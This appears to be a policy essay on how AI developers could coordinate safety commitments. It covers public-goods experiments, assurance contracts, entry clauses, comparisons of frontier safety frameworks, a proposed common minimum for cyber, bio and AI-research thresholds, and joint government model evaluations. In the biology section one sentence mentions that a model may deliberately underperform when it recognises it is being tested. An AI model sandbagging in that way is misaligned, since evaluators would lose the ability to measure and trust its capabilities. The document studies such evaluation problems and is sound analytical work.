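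Even in the group of ten, a member benefits from contributing only if each of the others contributes with a probability between about 44% and 67%. Outside that range, one contribution is unlikely to change the outcome, because the group will probably fail below it and succeed above it. If participation starts below 44%, imitation tends to reduce it to zero. If it starts higher, it tends to settle near 67%, where about one group in five still fails.

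LaCroix and Mohseni state that larger groups always weaken the tendency to cooperate, but the ordinary calculation of expected gains gives some exceptions. For example, if at least half the members must contribute and 90% of the population does, one more contribution is decisive 10% of the time in a group of two but 18% of the time in a group of three.

Size also does less harm if the members can agree in advance on who will contribute. Suppose 12 developers in the group of 20 have agreed to contribute and trust one another. Each knows that the effort will fail without its contribution, so it gives up 0.1 to avoid losing 0.5. Large groups are at a disadvantage mainly because their members cannot predict what the others will do, and a good agreement can reduce that uncertainty.

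The model also leaves out several features of AI development. It gives every member equal weight, but one frontier developer's refusal could matter more than the refusals of ten small companies. Unequal resources can also make it harder to share the work fairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an experiment on this, in which members of some groups started with different amounts of money, from €20 to €60.

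LaCroix and Mohseni assume that everyone who promises to contribute does so, though they acknowledge that costless promises can be dishonest and that costly signals are more reliable. Each member of the group in their model must also contribute fully or not at all, while a real company can run half the tests, or add safeguards in stages while watching what its competitors do.

### How people respond to a shared risk

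In 2008, Milinski and colleagues used real money to test the effect of perceived risk, in an experiment that *Resource heterogeneity* describes and repeats. Each player in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

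A player who gave a fair share of €20 had €20 left if the group succeeded. A player who gave nothing could still keep €40 if the group failed. On average, that chance was worth €4 when the risk of losing the money was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Only the 90% risk gave a group a clear financial reason to reach the target.

Most groups failed, and only about half succeeded even when the risk was 90%. High perceived risk helps but does not ensure success. A player who expects the others to fall short has no reason to contribute, and one who expects them to give more than their share may leave the work to them.

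*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. Communication did not change the behavior of committed free riders, but it helped more cooperative players keep cooperating after the group had fallen behind. A convenor of AI companies may therefore achieve more by helping willing developers coordinate than by trying to persuade the least willing one.

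### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know the exact amount. The experiment put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and said how many chips they intended to buy, but neither was binding.

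In the basic version, each group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, and eight of ten did. In a second version, the loss could range from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. In a third, the loss was €15, but the number of chips needed could be from 100 to 200. Average purchases fell from 151 chips to 77, and every group suffered the loss. In a fourth version, both the loss and the number of chips needed were uncertain, and again every group failed.

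The collapse happens because uncertainty about the target lowers the value of one more chip to its buyer. When the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. Nobody who cares only about money will pay €1 for it, so the free riding that a known target had prevented returns. The chip is still worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200.

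The same calculation gives a limit on how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Buying an expensive chip pays only if 15 divided by the width of the range is at least 0.95, the cost of a chip minus what it returns to its buyer. The range can therefore be at most 15.8 chips wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges, some narrower than this limit and some wider, with 100 players in each.

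| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the narrowest uncertain range had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The theory correctly predicted where cooperation would break down, although players still bought some chips when it predicted they would buy none. Their promises also became less reliable. Players used pledges to announce what they would do when the target was known, but to persuade others to give more when it was very uncertain.

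Groups are less likely to meet a known target when it is demanding. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens to keep or contribute toward a shared target. If a group fell short, its members lost 90% of what they had left. Every group reached a target of 100 tokens, half of what the group held, but only 64% reached a target of 150. Contributing a fair share of the higher target leaves a player with 10 tokens, not much more than the 4 left to a player who gives nothing and lets the group fail.

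Uncertainty about the target did less harm when the range of possible targets was lower. When the target could be anywhere from 50 to 150 tokens, contributions were not significantly lower than with a known target of 100, and 80% of groups gave at least 100. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, only 28% of groups gave 150. Some groups learned halfway through that they needed about 150 tokens instead of about 100. They gave more after learning this, but were not significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start.

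AI developers do not know at what level of capability a model could cause a catastrophe, or how much protection would prevent one. These experiments suggest that better estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be will do little to increase cooperation among developers who already take the risk seriously. Knowing where the danger begins would help more, but the estimate may have to be very precise and may come too late.

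The parties can instead attach a consequence to a point they choose themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that do not take part. If a government barred models that failed a particular test, developers would know exactly which result they needed, even though nobody would know whether passing made a model safe enough. The number of participants can also be a known target.

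### Promises that bind only if enough others join

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home loses 100. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build it gains 950. A resident might therefore not help, either because the work could be wasted or because the others could build the dike anyway.

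An assurance contract, which works like Admati and Perry's pledges, removes the first reason because the mayor starts work only if enough people sign up. Some crowdfunding sites do the same by refunding donors when a project misses its target. Residents can still free ride, however, unless the mayor will start only if everyone signs. A single refusal then stops the project, so no one can free ride, but residents who expect someone else to refuse have no reason to sign.

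Tabarrok's solution is to pay a bonus to the people who signed if the project fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a project is worth $100 to each person, signing costs $80, and everyone must sign. If the others sign, a person gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing. If the others don't, a person who signs receives the bonus. Signing is better in both cases, so everyone signs and the sponsor never has to pay.

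The result is weaker when the project needs only some of the group, because people can then hope to benefit without signing. They cannot all hold out, since anyone who signs a project that is going to fail collects the bonus. The result is weaker still when the sponsor does not know how much the project is worth to each person. In one of Tabarrok's examples with a large group, the contract that earns the sponsor the most succeeds only half the time. The best participation threshold is slightly above the number of people likely to sign, since that gives each person the greatest chance of deciding whether the project succeeds.

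*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested the idea on groups of ten students, who had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Every project was worth more than it cost. If a project failed, contributors always got their money back and, in some versions, a 20% bonus.

| Bonus if the project fails | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
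|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| On all contributions | 60.5% | 29 |
| Only on contributions in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant, but paying only early contributors cost the sponsor less. Without a bonus, projects that started slowly usually failed. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports a later experiment by the same three researchers, in which a buyer needed several owners to sell and owners could hold out for a better deal. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often as groups without one.

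Refunds alone may matter less. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) studied groups whose contributions brought some benefit at any level and a larger one if the group reached a threshold. Almost all groups reached it, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. This setup resembles safety research, which is useful even if the larger programme fails, more than it resembles a delay that only one developer adopts.

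### An entry clause for an AI safety agreement

Many treaties take effect only after a set number of countries ratify them. A similar rule could turn AI developers' conditional commitments into a single agreement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly doubted they could safely slow the race by themselves, and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

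Suppose there are seven frontier developers. Each promises that, once six of the seven have signed, it will hold back any model that fails a shared test for bioweapon risk until the model's safeguards are good enough. The agreement would have to name the developers, because six small companies would not substitute for six leading ones. It would also need a deadline for signing and a rule for what happens if a developer later leaves.

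A proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies the idea to employees. Those who sign would stop work on advancing AI models for an agreed number of months, but only once a minimum number of employees at every frontier lab in the world had signed. Requiring signatures at every lab prevents one lab from racing ahead while the others lose their researchers, but it also allows a single lab where few people dare to sign to block the whole plan. The proposal sensibly begins with a survey of what employees would accept, since nobody can set a good threshold without that information.

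The threshold is also hard to set for companies, because if all seven must sign, the last can demand concessions or refuse. If six are enough, each developer would prefer to stay out, because it could keep releasing models while its competitors wait. A lower threshold starts the agreement sooner but leaves more competitors outside it.

Developers also cannot hand over a safeguard in advance, as donors can with money. A crowdfunding site can collect every pledge once the project reaches its target, but a company that signed when the agreement looked unlikely to take effect could back out once it did. The company could be asked for a large deposit that it would lose if it backed out. Someone would have to pay any bonus for early signers. A government might offer them preference in public contracts, but companies could then sign an agreement they expected to fail just to collect the reward.

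American antitrust law may also be an obstacle. An article in Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little legal risk, because antitrust law is aimed at agreements between competitors, but the risk rises as the commitment becomes firmer. An entry clause is useful because it turns separate decisions into a firm joint commitment, so it probably needs government approval, or a government to impose the requirement itself.

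Finally, a conditional promise can become an excuse to do nothing until others agree. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. His reply is unfair to a company whose delay would achieve nothing unless its rivals joined, but reasonable when a company makes a useful safeguard, such as a bioweapon classifier, conditional on what everyone else does.

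### A few leading developers or everyone

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small, voluntary groups and separate policies, because each extra demand gives someone another reason to refuse. If such a group succeeds, others may copy it. Climate policy research provides some experimental support for this approach. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* tested the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's proposal to use many centres of decision-making rather than rely on one global agreement. Student volunteers did better with many centres.

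Another reason to start small in frontier AI is that a few companies build the most capable models. These companies are rivals, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed on how to regulate AI. It also quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that everyone at the frontier agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. The companies agree less about who should be in charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic said it would help build the systems for a credible pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

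One argument for wide membership is that events outside a group can harm its members, which LaCroix and Mohseni's model leaves out. In the model, each group succeeds or fails on its own, so members of a successful group escape the loss whatever happens in other groups. But an agreement among American companies would not protect them from a dangerous AI model built elsewhere. The economist Christian Catalini made this objection to "Pacing the Frontier", asking why China would wait if the American labs slowed down. Dangerous work may also move to companies outside the agreement. And a standard written by a few market leaders invites the suspicion, which The Next Web also reported, that they want to raise costs for smaller competitors.

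But wide membership can also weaken a standard, because a text that nearly every country can accept may require very little. LaCroix and Mohseni doubted that an attempt by the UN agency UNESCO to get its 193 member states to agree on AI ethics would be much more effective than earlier declarations. They suggested a common framework that would let each country work out the details.

Whether a small or large group works better depends on what the parties are trying to achieve. A few leaders can develop a shared test, or delay a capability that nobody else can yet build. The delay protects the public only while their lead lasts, so they would have to use that time to bring in the next developers. If many companies can already create a danger, a small agreement leaves out too many of them. Starting with the leading developers would be reasonable if the agreement let others join on the same terms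 and gave them a say in later requirements. The founders should include a Chinese developer as early as possible, because without one the others will find it hard to justify a costly delay at home.

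## Turning different risk thresholds into a common minimum

If several developers agree to hold back any model that fails a shared test, they also have to agree on what counts as failing. So far each has set its own limit, as the Seoul commitments allow. These limits are hard to compare, even when companies are worried about the same risk.

### What twelve safety frameworks have in common

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. It counts how many contain each of nine elements.

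| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

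Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds. Only seven companies intend to test the full extent of what a model can do. Without such tests, a company can report in good faith that its model is below a threshold even though a determined attacker could draw out capabilities above it.

This tally counts a vague threshold the same as a precise one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is more detailed, scoring twelve developers on 65 criteria and giving a reason for each of the 780 scores. Both comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR listed Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, but under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company's firm promises to delay depend on its lead and on its competitors' safety measures.

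### One danger, several thresholds

The companies word their thresholds quite differently, even for risks that nearly all of them track, such as cyberattacks. The OpenAI entries below come from its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company still applied in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, published in April, and keeps the previous version's cyber threshold. The entries for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft show the wording METR recorded in December 2025.

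| Developer and level | A model crosses the threshold if it can... | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Not stated |
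| Google DeepMind | help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them | Other public research and tools |
| Meta, one of three | automate the takeover of a well-protected corporate network cheaply or quickly | Black-market prices |
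| Microsoft, High | help a low- to medium-skilled attacker carry out highly disruptive attacks | Not stated |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* | |

OpenAI's thresholds are based on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold is based on how much harm would follow. That harm also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims defend themselves.

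The thresholds also differ in what they compare a model with. If Amazon counts rival AI models among the publicly available tools, its threshold becomes harder to cross each time a competitor releases a stronger model. Google DeepMind's baseline stays fixed, but when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are equally capable and less protected.

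The table understates Anthropic's position, because Anthropic also publishes a separate framework to comply with Californian law. That framework covers cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating models. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European rules. It has three cyber tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the High and Critical wording. A company's legal minimum can therefore differ from its own policy, so an outsider has to read both.

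*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes what such differences led to in April 2026. Two new models had attempted the same simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and started a restricted access programme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no cyber threshold, so it did not require a response to the stronger result. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but outsiders could not point to a threshold in the policy that required them.

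The gap between companies' thresholds is wider at the highest capability levels. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at that level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind has only one cyber level, so an equally capable model there would not have triggered a corresponding requirement.

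### A minimum and a way to measure it

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a shared measurement procedure. Every company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model reached a certain point, but any company could do so earlier. Both parts are necessary because two companies that adopt the same words but use different tests may still act at different levels of danger.

For cyber and biological risks, they first convert the different wordings into expected harm. Each route by which attackers could cause harm has its own estimate:

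expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. For each route, the method estimates harm with and without AI and takes the difference. It then adds up the differences and multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, 2 for open weights, and close to 0 for internal use only.

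Their cyber example assumes a model as capable as Mythos Preview and divides cybercrime into ten routes. One of them is ransom attacks on large companies. Without AI, the authors assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. AI adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The ten routes fall into three groups.

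| Kind of attack | Annual harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attacks in large numbers | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled attacks on large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| Attacks by elite groups and states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

The method requires comparing all harm with AI to all harm without it, but the example's total counts only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm on that route would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The same change to the other simple and skilled attacks would bring the total to about $164 billion.

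The next table shows how the total changes with the form of release and with the cost of cybercrime before AI, in billions of dollars.

| Release | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Access for vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
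| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, an amount from California's law on frontier AI. By that standard, public access to such a model is too dangerous, but internal use is acceptable. Access for vetted customers would be acceptable if the vetting works.

### Data and guesses in the cyber estimate

Two of the inputs come from measurements. Lukosiute and colleagues estimated the $500 billion by scaling up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and by using figures on security spending. Their 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview's ten attempts on the simulated network. In an earlier evaluation, the same model succeeded three times in ten, and success in a simulation is at best a rough guide to success against a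 real company.

The rest is guesswork, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the figures for the ten routes so that they would add up to $500 billion. They also had to guess how many attempts AI would add, how often most of these would succeed, and how much each form of release would reduce misuse. Changing one assumption at a time has these effects on the estimate for public access:

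| Changed assumption | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Skilled attacks succeed 20% of the time, as in GPT-5.5's test | $55.9 billion |
| Skilled attacks succeed 8.4% of the time | $52.4 billion |
| AI defences prevent half the harm added by simple attacks | $43.1 billion |
| AI helps existing attackers as much as new ones | $164 billion |

The 8.4% is the paper's own alternative estimate, calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. It is about a seventh of the rate in the simulation, and the paper does not resolve the difference.

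The conclusion about public access depends on comparing yearly totals with California's $1 billion figure, which refers to damage from a single incident. Every figure in the table is far above $1 billion, but most of the $67.9 billion comes from a very large number of small incidents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. $1 billion is also only 0.2% of $500 billion, and any model that increased cybercrime by more than that would fail, however ordinary the extra crimes were. A yearly total needs its own limit, and someone would have to decide how much additional crime is acceptable in return for a model's benefits.

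The result for vetted customers is the most useful for a company planning a release, but also the weakest. It depends on several guesses, including that vetting cuts misuse by the least skilled attackers to a thousandth of its level under public access. If vetting let through a little over three times the guessed amount of misuse, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. Nobody has published the measurements that would settle this, such as how often false identities pass the checks.

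### From harm to a cyber trigger

Under the proposed trigger, a model would reach the common minimum once it completed the whole simulated attack at least some of the time, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and fixed software around it. No model released before 2026 had done this. The trigger does not depend on the dollar figures, and a threshold between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding is easier to defend than one between success rates of, say, 4% and 6%.

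The harm estimates alone would have led to a different threshold. With no successful attacks on large companies, the estimated total harm from public access falls only to $49.9 billion, because nearly three quarters of the original figure comes from simple attacks that the simulation does not cover. A less capable model would probably also give less help with those attacks, but the example includes no estimate of how much less. The simulation is a reasonable warning sign for one kind of attack but a poor measure of the total harm that the method is meant to limit.

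The rule for handling chance results also needs work. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a decision doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this condition. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. If the lower end had to exceed 1%, ten attempts would have to include at least two successes.

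Even one success may be good evidence, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by accident. The number of attempts then matters, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in forty. The paper rightly calls for fixing the number in advance.

Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview reached this minimum in April, so it no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. The levels that matter for decisions about new models are the higher ones, which cover models that find vulnerabilities by themselves and models that break into well-defended targets. The proposal does not give these levels equally precise triggers.

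### Why biology has no number yet

The companies' wording is closer for biological weapons, at least at the lower level. Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, OpenAI to novices, and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors". But similar wording is weak evidence of a common standard. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met its upper threshold, read literally, and it rewrote that threshold in May.

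Anterola and colleagues decided they could not responsibly propose a number. Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against surveys and breach reports, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data for checking estimates of how many are attempted, how likely they are to succeed or how much harm they would cause. Experts can still give estimates, but there is no record of past attacks that would show whose are right.

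There is also no test like the simulated network. Such a test would have to cover the whole process, remain difficult enough to separate strong models from weaker ones, and give results that several organisations had confirmed. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work, come closest, but other organisations cannot repeat them. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. A model may also deliberately underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

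Tests that cover only some stages of an attack are misleading, because an attacker has to complete every stage and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. If one stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attempt has at most a 1% chance, however much a model helps with the others. Current models help most with finding information, while the hardest stages require materials and practical skill. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker may be able to get around a difficult stage, and laboratory automation is making practical skill less of a barrier.

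Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would set if they had the evidence. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, though these estimates do not exist yet. A computer would then run many simulations that reflect the experts' uncertainty. A model would reach the minimum if, in at least a tenth of the simulations, its help raised the overall chance of success by more than a chosen factor, such as two, with the gains at the stages that are hardest now.

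In the meantime, developers could agree that a company must apply the safeguards until it can show they are unnecessary. This rule would build on what Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did for GPT-5, when each strengthened its protections without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold. Developers would still need some agreement on what evidence is good enough.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

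Some thresholds concern models that speed up AI development itself. Faster development could bring many other dangers sooner, but it has no single route to harm and no precedent to base an estimate on. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the rate of progress directly.

OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement includes a model that makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Anthropic's refers to double the normal rate, and Google DeepMind's to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If "several months" means three, OpenAI's threshold adds as much progress as a year at Anthropic's rate. Three months at five times the normal speed bring 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double speed brings 24 months' worth, so both are 12 months' worth more than usual.

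The authors chose five times the normal rate for at least three months as the common minimum. It is the more demanding speed to reach, and Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to include it. They measure progress with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For two models from the same company, with scores *C*₁ and *C*₂ and release dates *t*₁ and *t*₂, the rate of progress is

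*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

The company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times its earlier rate and the models are at least three months apart.

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so Anthropic's models were improving by about 43.6 points a year. The earlier rate comes from two older Claude models, released 357 days apart, which scored 122 and 138, a gain of 16.4 points a year. Progress had therefore accelerated by a factor of about 2.7, well short of five.

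However, the rule can miss a long, slower acceleration. A company that progresses at 2.7 times the normal speed for a year makes about 20 months of extra progress, far more than the 12 months used to equate the two thresholds, but never triggers the rule. A limit on accumulated extra progress would catch both this kind of acceleration and a short burst.

The equivalence with Anthropic's threshold has also become doubtful. The proposal is dated July 20 but uses Anthropic's wording from April. On July 8, Anthropic changed the threshold to require double the fastest sustained rate observed without significant help from AI, as well as double the expected rate. If that fastest rate were 1.5 times the proposal's baseline, doubling it would mean three times the baseline. A year at that speed would bring 24 months of extra progress instead of 12, so Anthropic's threshold could then be harder to reach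 than the supposed minimum.

Anthropic also requires that the automation of research plausibly explain much of the acceleration. The common minimum would count acceleration whether it came from automation or just more computing power. Anterola and colleagues defend this by arguing that faster progress makes other AI risks worse whatever its cause. Outsiders can calculate their measure from published scores, but a company could stay below the threshold by delaying a release. The measure also lags, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help.

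### Objections to a common minimum

A figure such as $67.9 billion can mislead people who never see the guesses behind it. Anterola and colleagues did not carry the uncertainty in each input through to the result, so even the range in their release table reflects only one unknown. But a phrase like "severe scale" rests on similar guesses, which readers can't see. Because the method uses separate figures for attempts, success and harm, a critic can dispute one of them and see whether the answer changes. That makes the method useful for deciding what to measure next. Regulators should not yet use the dollar totals from Anterola and colleagues to approve or forbid a release, and they themselves advise against using their unvalidated figures this way.

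Capability and outcome triggers can also go off at different times. A model that exceeds OpenAI's High threshold in a test may add little expected harm if only a few employees can use it, so Google DeepMind's threshold might not apply. A model can also add serious harm while it is still below a capability threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, objects that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. In the cyber example, too, most of the added harm comes from simple attacks. A common minimum could use both kinds of trigger in sequence. The company would first run a capability test, which is quick. If the model reached the threshold, the company would have to add basic safeguards and estimate the harm, then use that estimate in deciding whether to release the model. Evidence of serious misuse should start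 the same process for a model that stayed below the threshold.

A minimum can also become the norm, which is a harder problem. A company that meets an official minimum can cite it to anyone who asks for more, and lawmakers may copy it into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. The danger is greatest when the minimum comes from the least demanding company policy, as the one for automated research was meant to. The cyber minimum would at least have added a cyber trigger to Anthropic's policy, which had none.

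Anterola and colleagues reply that companies remain free to be stricter, and that a minimum relieves the pressure to match a competitor's weaker rules. This argument is strongest for containment, where raising the weakest safeguards is worth some loss of ambition among the leaders. It is less convincing for safety research, because the leaders may contribute most of the research.

Some companies may also keep raising their safeguards together. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at a similar cost. But the promise applies only when Anthropic has "strong evidence" of what the competitor has done, which is hard to get while each company measures its safeguards differently.

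## What lets many parties use the same safety tests

A common minimum standard needs a test that gives the same result when someone at another company or in another country runs it. An assessment standard also needs several other properties if many parties are to use it, and each has a drawback.

| Property | What it means in practice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable and reproducible | Two teams that test the same model get about the same result | Shared code and logs, and staff time to trace differences |
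| Affordable | A small developer or a poorer country can run the test and repeat it | Less precision, or a subsidy |
| Confidential where necessary | Testing does not expose trade secrets or dangerous material | Outsiders can check less |
| Valid across languages | A score means the same in Kiswahili as in English | Native speakers to adapt prompts and check scoring |
| Valid across products | Chatbots and agents each face suitable tasks | Several tests instead of one |
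| Hard to train for | A good score predicts behaviour on new questions | A steady supply of secret questions |
| Dated versions | Every score names the version behind it | Retesting after each update |
| Open to stricter local rules | A country can ask for more without writing its own test | Separate local questions and pass marks |

### What happened when governments ran the same test

Government institutes have worked since 2024 on getting matching results. Their group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British member, UK AISI, lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and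 the United States. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found three published joint exercises.

| Exercise | Named participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | One model on school mathematics, reading comprehension and 14 languages |
| February 2025 | All members except the US | Two models on harmful requests in ten languages |
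| July 2025 | All members except the US | Two models as agents on fraud and data leakage in nine languages, and two models on hacking tasks |

The 2024 exercise tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. For the mathematics test, all three teams showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams exchanged code and transcripts, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Without these fixes, a model held to a pass mark of 93% would have failed in Singapore and passed in the US.

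The reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make up answers. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. No team had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had asked the model to reason first and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others had used basic ones.

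A standard has to state whether it measures a model's ordinary performance or its best performance, which matters more for dangerous capabilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guide from the NAAIMES network, recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way but allows them to adapt prompts to each model when they want its best performance.

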